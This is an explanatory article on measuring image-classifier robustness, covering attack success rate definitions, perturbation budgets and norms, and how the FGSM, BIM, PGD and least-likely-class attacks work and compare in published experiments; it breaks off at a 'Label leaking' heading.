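# Testing classifier robustness with FGSM, PGD and least-likely-class attacks: what attack success rates show

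## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs on which a small, deliberately chosen change makes a classifier fail. Researchers use it to judge how well an image classifier resists attack, and people who propose a defence usually cite a low ASR as evidence that it works. The rate also depends on how large a change the attacker may make, what the attacker knows, what counts as a failure, which inputs are included in the denominator and how thoroughly the attack searches, so two careful papers can report different rates for the same model without either being wrong.

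### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label. The image x is a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so x has 3,072 entries. A neural network with weights θ computes a probability for every class from x, and the label f(x) is the class with the highest probability.

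Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

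An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. This gradient has one number for each entry of x, the rate at which the loss changes as that entry increases. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), backpropagation, which training already uses, computes it efficiently. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD use the gradient to change the input in ways that increase the loss. FGSM takes one step, and PGD takes many.

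An adversarial example is an image that a small change of this kind has pushed to a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported them in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give an image a label they had chosen, and compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

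The direction of a change matters far more than its size. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why using a model that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, where the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by ε × m × n. This effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random shifts move the total much less because they mostly cancel out.

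This is also why random testing is a poor substitute for an attack, which searches for failures deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

### The threat model

An attacker who can alter an image without limit can always change the label a classifier gives it, so a claim of robustness means little without rules for the attacker. These rules form the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals.

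The attacker's capabilities usually amount to a limit on the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the changed image and the original. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single entry, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets ε at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

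Each of these limits allows perturbations that the other rules out. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 entries by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change a single entry by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. An ASR therefore can't be interpreted without its norm, and the choice of ε matters just as much when comparing defences.

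The pixel scale causes a more mundane confusion. Image files commonly store each entry as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most code divides by 255 before passing the image to a network. The budget has to go through the same division:

ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) always states ε on the 0 to 255 scale, so its 8 is the same budget as RobustBench's 8/255. Rounding also produces nearly identical values of ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists results for ε = 8/255 separately from those for ε = 0.031, which is 7.9 on the 0 to 255 scale. Some networks use their own input scale. In a demonstration on GoogLeNet, a classifier for larger photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007,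 which on that network's scale corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. That step is 0.0039 on a 0 to 1 scale.

These attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this much knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A defence that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but the converse does not hold.

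The success rate also depends on the attack's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the label the attacker chose. Every targeted success on a wrong label is also an untargeted success, so with a perfect search and the same inputs, the targeted rate could not exceed the untargeted rate.

Critics of a defence must also keep to its threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger change may be worth knowing about but does not break the defence.

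### Three measures and their formulas

Take a test set of N images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and write xᵢ′ for the changed image that an attack returns. The three basic measures are:

clean accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

robust accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ) / N

ASR = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ) / (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

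A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so an image that the model already misclassifies cannot count towards robust accuracy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same ASR formula for untargeted attacks. All three formulas assume that the classifier labels every input, so a classifier that can reject inputs needs further rules.

Clean accuracy is almost no guide to robust accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which means its ASR was 100%.

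The defence that matters most in what follows is adversarial training, which generates attacked versions of training images throughout training and teaches the model to give them their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its aim as

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data, the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training.

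### What the denominator does

Suppose two models face the same 1,000 test images. Model A gets 900 right, and an attack then fools it on 360 of those. Model B gets 700 right, and the attack fools it on 210 of those. B looks more robust by ASR, which is 30% (210/700) for B and 40% (360/900) for A. A has the higher measured robust accuracy, however, because it still labels 540 of the 1,000 images correctly under attack (54%), while B labels 490 correctly (49%).

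There is no paradox here. The ASR leaves out the images that a model gets wrong without any help from an attacker, and B has 300 of those against A's 100. A simple identity, given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, connects the two measures:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for A and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for B. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) rearranges the same relation to compute the ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy.

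Some papers divide by the whole test set instead of only the images classified correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does this and counts every wrong label after the attack, including labels that were already wrong. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, use the same denominator but count every image whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. This second rate can't be calculated from the example's numbers, because they don't show how many of the initially misclassified images would change to another wrong label or to the right one. The table shows the results for models A and B. Its second row assumes that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

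| What the figure counts | Divided by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean, wrong after the attack | Images right when clean | 40% | 30% |
| Wrong after the attack | All images | 46% | 51% |
| Label changed by the attack | All images | 36% to 46% | 21% to 51% |
| Right after the attack (measured robust accuracy) | All images | 54% | 49% |

Papers call each of the first three rows an attack success rate. Model B looks better on the first, model A looks better on the second, and either could look better on the third. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that the competing definitions of an adversarial example nearly coincide when a classifier is highly accurate and small changes do not alter the true class. This reasonably applies to a model with 95% clean accuracy, but not to model B, which has 70%. Many other defended models also lose clean accuracy.

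The denominator can also differ between targeted and untargeted attacks. Dong and colleagues divide their untargeted rate by the number of images classified correctly before the attack and their targeted rate by the number of all images, so the two rates are not directly comparable even within one benchmark.

Robust accuracy mixes a model's resistance to attack with its ordinary competence, so Djilani and colleagues prefer an ASR. But an ASR can hide poor accuracy, which is a worse flaw. On a balanced test set with ten classes, a classifier that answers "cat" to every image has a clean accuracy of 10%. No attack can change its answer, so its ASR is 0%, the best possible score. Its robust accuracy is also 10%, which shows how poor the classifier is. An ASR should at least come with the clean accuracy and the denominator, so that readers can work out the rest.

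### Lower and upper bounds

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the classifier on the modified image and measuring the image's distance from the original. If the label is wrong, the distance is within ε and the pixel values are valid, the image is an adversarial example, and no later discovery can change that.

A failed attack does not show that no adversarial example exists within the budget. The search may have used too few steps, steps of the wrong size, or a gradient that the defence had made useless. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers cannot tell from robust accuracy alone, the standard benchmark figure, whether a high value reflects a strong defence or a weak attack.

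It follows that measurement errs in one direction only:

measured ASR ≤ true ASR

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Here, the true ASR means the rate a perfect attack would reach on the same images. A measured ASR of 40% means that at least 40% of the attacked images have adversarial examples within the budget. The other 60% may also have adversarial examples that the attack failed to find.

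The gap between the measured and true figures can be very large. One of the defended CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Its robust accuracy was 89.48% under one gradient-based attack and 0.00% under another with the same budget, so testing with only the first would have made the model look highly robust.

Checking every allowed change to each test image would give the exact robust accuracy, but there are far too many to check. With a budget of 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which makes up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Mathematical proof can sometimes give a lower bound on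 robust accuracy, while attacks can only give an upper bound.

Model A's robust accuracy of 54% and model B's 49% are both upper bounds, so A's true robust accuracy may not be higher than B's. If a better attack fooled A on 560 images and B on 220, the figures would fall to 34% and 48%, and B would rank higher.

### Combining attacks input by input

Since any single success is conclusive, it makes no difference which attack found it. An evaluator can therefore run several attacks and count an image as fooled if at least one of them works. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 400 of 1,000 images that it classifies correctly when clean, and that 250 images are common to both. Together they fool it on

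400 + 400 − 250 = 550

images. Each attack alone gives an ASR of 40%, and the combination gives 55%.

Averaging the attacks' success rates would give 40% again. Adding a third attack that fools the model on only 100 images, all of them among the 550, would lower the average ASR to 30% although the model has not improved. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected to a benchmark because it averaged over attacks when it should have used the most effective attack against each defence. Counting input by input goes further, because the most effective attack may differ from one image to the next.

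AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced, counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 92.80%, the four attacks run separately gave robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, an average of 47%. Counted together, they gave 29.35%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the strongest single attack therefore failed on 184 images where another attack succeeded.

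Getting the combined count doesn't require running all four attacks on every image. Croce and colleagues apply the attacks in sequence, running each one only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Scionis and colleagues extend the principle from a yes-or-no count to distances. They use a pool of attacks that each look for the smallest successful change, and keep the smallest one found for each image. Adding an attack to the pool either tightens the bound or leaves it unchanged, so an attack that hasn't been invented yet might still tighten it.

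## How FGSM, PGD and the iterative least-likely-class attack work

FGSM, BIM, PGD and ILLC all follow the gradient of the loss. FGSM takes a single step, while BIM takes many small ones. PGD adds random starting points to BIM, and ILLC replaces the correct label in the loss with the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. These differences explain which adversarial examples each attack fails to find.

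### Deriving FGSM

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, with entries g₁ to gₙ. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly a linear function of δ:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

FGSM treats this approximation as if it held across the whole budget and picks the allowed δ that makes the right-hand side largest. The first term does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. Under the ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε whatever the other entries do, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ on its own. The best choice is δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε when gᵢ is negative. Put together, these choices give

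x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces each entry of g with 1, −1 or 0. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, reaches the same answer through Hölder's inequality, which shows that no change within the budget can make the sum larger.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each entry separately, so even an entry with a tiny gradient should move the full ε. The ℓ2 limit applies to all the entries together, and Chan shows that the best step is then ε × g divided by the length of g. For g = (3, −0.1), the ℓ∞ step is (ε, −ε), while the ℓ2 step is almost entirely in the first entry.

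FGSM needs one gradient computation per image. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it because they suspected that neural networks are close enough to linear for the approximation to work. They reasoned that designers favour components that are linear over much of their range because these make a network easier to train. However, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) that raising the loss by a given amount is a sensible way to look for a mistake but does not guarantee a wrong label.

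### A linear model, where FGSM is exact

For example, a model might choose between two classes by the sign of 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. For the input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), which belongs to the positive class, this expression equals 1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. This value is the input's margin, and the model classifies the input correctly as long as the margin stays above zero.

The loss for such a model is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which rises as the margin falls. The signs of its gradient are therefore the opposite of the signs of the weights (2, −1, 0.5), and FGSM subtracts ε from x₁ and x₃ and adds ε to x₂. Each entry lowers the margin by ε times the size of its weight:

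margin after FGSM = 0.9 − (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 0.9 − 3.5ε

With ε = 0.25, the input becomes (0.25, 0.65, 0.35) and the margin is 0.025, so the model still classifies it correctly. Raising ε to 0.3 makes the input (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) and the margin −0.15, so the model misclassifies it.

FGSM finds the most damaging change here, because no other change within the budget lowers the margin by more than 3.5ε. Its failure at ε = 0.25 therefore proves that the input has no adversarial example at that budget. A failed attack normally doesn't prove this. The direction of the change also matters. Each of the three entries can move up or down by the full 0.3, which gives eight combinations, and only FGSM's fools the model. The next best leaves a margin of 0.15.

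FGSM finds the worst input for this model even though the loss is not linear, because the margin is linear and the loss always rises when the margin falls. At ε = 0.3, the loss rises from 0.34 to 0.77, while the linear approximation predicts 0.64. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, the standard name for this kind of model. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

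With more than two classes, exactness is no longer guaranteed even for a linear model, because each wrong class has its own weights and one change to the input usually can't align with all of them.

### A curved loss, where one step overshoots

In a neural network the margin usually bends as the image changes. Suppose that when an attacker moves an image a distance δ in FGSM's direction, the margin is

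margin = 50(δ − 0.1)² − 0.2

and that the model is again wrong when the margin is negative. On the clean image the margin is 0.3, and it falls at a rate of 10 per unit of δ. The table compares the margin with what a straight line at that slope predicts.

| Distance δ | Straight-line prediction | Actual margin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.075 | Wrong |
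| 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | Wrong |
| 0.2 | −1.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.3 | −2.7 | 1.8 | Right |

FGSM with ε = 0.3 tests only the bottom row, where the attack fails. The model is wrong for every δ between about 0.037 and 0.163, so a first step of 0.05 would have been enough for the attack to succeed.

A larger ε can therefore lower FGSM's success rate. On this image, FGSM succeeds at ε = 0.05 and 0.1 but fails at 0.3. A perfect attack that succeeds at 0.1 would also succeed at 0.3, since every change allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.3. So if a model looks more robust to FGSM as ε grows, FGSM is missing adversarial examples that exist, and its success rate at the larger ε understates the model's vulnerability.

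Real networks have this shape, especially after training on FGSM examples. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) took images that a network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along the step. The network misclassified some of these images partway along, and the share rose as it lost its resistance to PGD. They attribute this to training on attacked images only at the full distance ε, which lets the network lower its loss there without lowering it at shorter distances. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, where networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. They recommended drawing a random ε for each training image.

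*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case of the problem in a network trained at a budget of 8/255. Under FGSM, the network's accuracy dropped sharply at ε = 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The paper also discusses "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss is lower than that of the clean image. The worked example produces one, because the FGSM step to δ = 0.3 is meant to raise the loss but lowers it from 0.55 to 0.15.

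Recomputing the gradient after the step is one way to detect the curvature. In the worked example, the slope of the margin is −10 at the start and +20 at δ = 0.3, so the direction that raised the loss at the start lowers it at the end. Teymourian and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two gradients as a warning signal for training. The cosine stays high while the loss is nearly linear and falls towards zero when the loss bends sharply. An attacker can also try several distances along FGSM's direction. The Foolbox attack library's documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, describes an FGSM with this option. Success rates from this version are not comparable with those from the single-step version.

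### BIM takes many small steps

Trying several distances still leaves the attack on one straight line. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, let the path bend by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method (BIM) works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, so x⁰ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xᵗ, using the correct label y.
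3. Move every entry by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every entry so that it stays within ε of its clean value and within the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

On the 0 to 255 scale with ε = 8, clipping keeps an entry that starts at 100 between 92 and 108. An entry that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, because no pixel value can exceed 255.

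BIM can produce a different perturbation from FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each step. If it kept using the clean image's gradient, the small steps would add up to the FGSM step. In the curved example, BIM with α = 0.05 fools the model on its first step and reaches the lowest margin, −0.2, on its second.

The step size can still make the attack fail. With α = 0.15, BIM moves to δ = 0.15, where the margin is −0.075 and the model misclassifies the image. The slope is reversed there, so the next step goes back to 0, and the attack alternates between these two points. It ends on an adversarial example if the number of steps is odd and on the clean image if the number is even.

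An attack therefore needs a rule for which image to keep. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) distinguishes two versions of BIM: BIM-A stops as soon as the model is wrong, and BIM-B runs every step to push the image far past the boundary between classes. BIM-A would keep the successful image at δ = 0.15, while BIM-B would miss it if it ran an even number of steps and returned only the final image.

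Another option is to keep the image with the highest loss, which is the default in the robustness library from Mądry's research group. That works in the curved example, but with several classes it can discard a success. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 at one step and a wrong label 0.45. The model is wrong, and its loss is 0.92. If a later step lowers the correct label's probability to 0.2 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, each of them gets about 0.09. The loss rises to 1.61, but the model is right again. The safest way to measure a success rate is to check the predicted label at every step and record a success if any of them is wrong. This adds little computation, since the model already processes each of those images to compute its gradient.

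### PGD adds random starts and restarts

BIM always starts from the clean image, so on a given model it follows the same path every time, and that path may lead nowhere. Suppose a photograph shows a husky, and the model's only other labels are malamute and airplane. Along some direction, with δ anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, the husky score leads the other two by

lead over malamute = 40(δ − 0.1)² + 0.1

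lead over airplane = 0.8 + 4δ

The lead over malamute never falls below 0.1. The lead over airplane becomes negative once δ is below −0.2, so this image does have adversarial examples within the budget. But at the clean image, the lead over malamute is smaller and shrinks faster, so the loss rises most quickly as δ increases. BIM with steps of 0.05 moves to 0.05 and then to 0.10, where the loss starts to fall again. It then keeps alternating between those two points, and the model classifies the image correctly at both.

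Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, changes where the search begins:

1. Add a random change between −ε and ε to every entry of the clean image, and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and step by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back to the nearest image within the budget.
4. Repeat from 2 for a fixed number of steps.
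5. Start again from a new random point as often as the compute budget allows, and count a success if any run finds one.

For the husky, a run that starts left of about δ = −0.106 moves further left and ends in a misclassification. Just under a third of random starts land there, so with ten independent starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

Under the ℓ∞ limit, projection is the same as BIM's clipping. Projection under the ℓ2 limit shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that, and the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. The name "projected gradient descent" can be confusing because the attack increases the loss. It comes from optimisation, where the standard task is to minimise a function, and Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as descent on the negative of the loss.

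Step size and number of steps must be chosen with the random start in mind, because together they limit how far an entry can move from it. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, which can move an entry by at most 0.4. An entry that starts at one edge of its range would have to move 0.6 to reach the other. They trained their CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8 and 7 steps of 2, which can move an entry by at most 14 when the full range is 16. Their hardest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of the same size, enough to cross it. More steps and more starts also take more compute. Their longest MNIST attack ran 100 steps from each of 20 starts, which took 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM takes one.

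Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different images, but their final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. If they are right, restarts should add little on most images. Restarts can still change the result on an image that the model only just classifies correctly, because a slightly higher loss may be enough. The conjecture is also about typical images, and individual images can depart from it, as the husky does.

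### What papers mean by "PGD"

PGD differs from BIM only in its random start, because BIM's clipping is already a projection, as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains. Papers and software use the two names loosely, however. *TabAttackBench* (2025) lists both the random start and the projection as additions that PGD makes to BIM. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) uses the names interchangeably and starts its attack from the clean image.

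Software libraries also use the names BIM and PGD inconsistently. In the attack library CleverHans, the class "ProjectedGradientDescent" runs either BIM or PGD, depending on its random-start setting. The robustness library, whose developers popularised PGD with random starts, turns off both random starts and restarts by default, so a user who accepts the defaults and reports a "PGD" result has in effect run BIM. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) correctly implements BIM as PGD without the random start, but wrongly states that the original BIM targeted the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues presented BIM and the least-likely-class attack as separate methods.

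Versions of PGD differ in more than the starting point. Chan gives a formula that limits each step to the budget and clips the result only to the valid pixel range. Several such steps can carry an image well outside the original budget, and the success rate would then be for a larger ε than the one stated. To identify an attack described as "PGD with 20 steps", a reader therefore also needs the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts, the projection and the rule for which image to keep.

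### ILLC aims at the least likely class

FGSM, BIM and PGD are usually untargeted. Kurakin and colleagues thought this was good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose few classes are easy to tell apart. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them nearly identical, so an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they considered an uninteresting error. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of confusing Siberian huskies with Alaskan malamutes, an easy and fairly harmless mistake.

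The iterative least-likely-class attack (ILLC) demands a more serious mistake, such as labelling a dog as an airplane. For a well-trained classifier, the class with the lowest probability usually looks nothing like the correct one. The attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the model's probabilities on the clean image, and take the class with the lowest one as the target, y_LL.
2. Start from the clean image, so x⁰ = x.
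3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, using y_LL as if it were the correct label.
4. Move every entry by α against the sign of this gradient, which lowers the loss for y_LL.
5. Clip as in BIM, and repeat from 3 for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵗ − α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y_LL)) )

The formula differs from BIM's only in the label and the minus sign. Lowering the loss for y_LL raises the model's probability for that class. The target has to stay fixed because if the attack chose a new least likely class at every step, it would switch targets as soon as the current target's probability began to rise.

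ILLC never uses the correct label, which is an advantage against models trained on FGSM examples. Kurakin and colleagues found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that such a model can learn to recognise the correct label from the pattern of an FGSM change. They also used x − ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)), which is the one-step version of ILLC, as FGSM is of BIM.

For both BIM and ILLC, Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 8 these are 12 and 10, so the attack takes 10 steps. Both equal 20 at ε = 16, and above that ε + 4 is smaller. They chose this rule by judgement, so that the perturbation could reach ε with a manageable amount of computation.

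Ten steps of size 1 with a budget of 8 leave little room for changes of direction. An entry that moves the wrong way once can still reach the edge, since nine steps forward and one back make 8, but one that moves the wrong way twice only gets to 6. These settings made sense in 2016, when attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took considerable computation. An ILLC run of 10 steps may fail to reach a target as distant as the least likely class because it stops too early.

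### Two ways to count an ILLC success

An ILLC run can yield two different success rates. Over the images that the model classifies correctly when clean, they are

target rate = (number of images with f(x′) = y_LL) / (number of images attacked)

any-error rate = (number of images with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of images attacked)

Suppose ILLC attacks 1,000 such images, and the model gives 620 the target label, 280 a different wrong label and 100 the correct label. The target rate is 62% and the any-error rate is 90%. If BIM fools the same model on 800 of these images, ILLC looks weaker than BIM by its target rate and stronger by its any-error rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that ILLC succeeds on more than 99% of images, but it counts any error as a success, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 99% of the images reached the target class.

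Restricting both rates to correctly classified images excludes misclassified images whose least likely class is the correct one. On such an image, an ILLC run that reached its target would correct the model's mistake.

Reaching the target is harder than causing any error, because the target has to beat every other class and starts with the lowest score. For example, a larger model might give a husky photograph scores of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and −3 for airplane, its lowest-scoring class. Malamute needs to gain just over 1 point on husky, while airplane needs to gain more than 8. Suppose ILLC changes the scores to 2, 2.5 and 1. Airplane has gained 7 points on husky but is still the lowest of the three, and the model now classifies the photograph as a malamute. The run counts as a success in the any-error rate but not in the target rate.

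ILLC's any-error rate can exceed the success rate of an untargeted attack, even though the untargeted attack has the easier goal. When this happens, the untargeted search has missed some adversarial examples, because a perfect search would do at least as well as ILLC. Kurakin and colleagues found a large gap at ε = 16, where an undefended ImageNet classifier had an error rate of 100% under ILLC and 78% under BIM.

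The gradients suggest two reasons. Write zⱼ for the model's score for class j and pⱼ for its probability. For cross-entropy loss, the untargeted attack follows the sign of

sum over wrong classes j of pⱼ × (∇zⱼ − ∇z_y)

Each wrong class pulls the image in its own direction, weighted by its current probability, so the likeliest wrong classes dominate. In the three-label example, the model gives the clean image a 29.5% probability of being a malamute and a 21.9% probability of being an airplane. The true class's lead over malamute also shrinks twice as fast as its lead over airplane, so BIM moves right and gets stuck. ILLC starts from the same point but targets airplane, so it moves left from the first step and fools the model on its fifth step of 0.05, without random restarts.

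The other reason is rounding. When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and all the weights in the untargeted sum are close to 0. Their size normally doesn't matter, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's score leads the others by about 17. The part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's score then disappears, and the remaining signs can point the wrong way. On such an image, ILLC's direction is approximately ∇z_LL − ∇z_y, where z_LL is the target's score. Neither term shrinks as the model grows more confident, so ILLC still has a usable direction.

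ILLC can also do worse than BIM on a particular image. If a small perturbation could change the label from husky to malamute but not to airplane, ILLC could use all its steps moving toward airplane while the classifier still predicts husky. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and combine their results for each image.

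## Experiments that change only the attack

A researcher can measure how much a success rate depends on the attack by running several attacks on the same trained network, with the same images and perturbation budget. Any difference in the results then comes from the attacks. Each success proves that the network can be fooled on that image within the budget, so the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks is the best available estimate of robust accuracy. Every other attack overstates robust accuracy by at least the difference between its result and the lowest one.

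This design compares attacks only with one another, so it cannot show how far the strongest one falls short of a perfect attack. Similar results from different attacks are reassuring only to the extent that the attacks search in different ways, and many of those below differ only in their settings.

### One step against many on ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. Half of the images in each training batch were adversarial examples made with a single step towards the least likely class. For each example, they drew a random ε of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They then attacked the network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the same one-step attack and with BIM and ILLC. Their baseline was an Inception v3 without adversarial training. The table gives the accuracies at ε = 16.

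| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| ILLC | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training appeared to almost solve the problem when the one-step attack was the only test, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It gave almost no protection against BIM and ILLC, and under BIM the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one. If the images that the trained network misclassified when clean stayed misclassified under attack, its ASR was about 5% under the one-step attack, 70% under BIM and 98% under ILLC. Kurakin and colleagues computed the BIM and ILLC figures after 140,000 training iterations and the others after about 150,000. Clean accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between these two checkpoints, so the extra training can't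 explain a gap of 50 points or more.

The gap was already present at a budget as small as ε = 2, where BIM takes only two or three steps. BIM cut the trained network's accuracy to 30.0%, while the single-step attack left it at 73.5%. Training provided some protection at this budget, since accuracy under ILLC was 29.1% for the trained network and 23.3% for the undefended one. At ε = 4, these figures were 7.5% and 5.5%.

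In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) later isolated what the extra steps contribute. They attacked 18 undefended ImageNet networks on images from a common set of 1,000, excluding those each network already misclassified. They gave each image a random target class and counted a success only if the network chose that class. Targeted FGSM succeeded on fewer than 3% of images at every setting, and its success rate fell as ε increased. Ten steps, each a tenth as long, reached the target on most images for all 18 networks. The total distance was the same in both attacks, so the improvement came from recomputing the gradient at each step.

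### Label leaking

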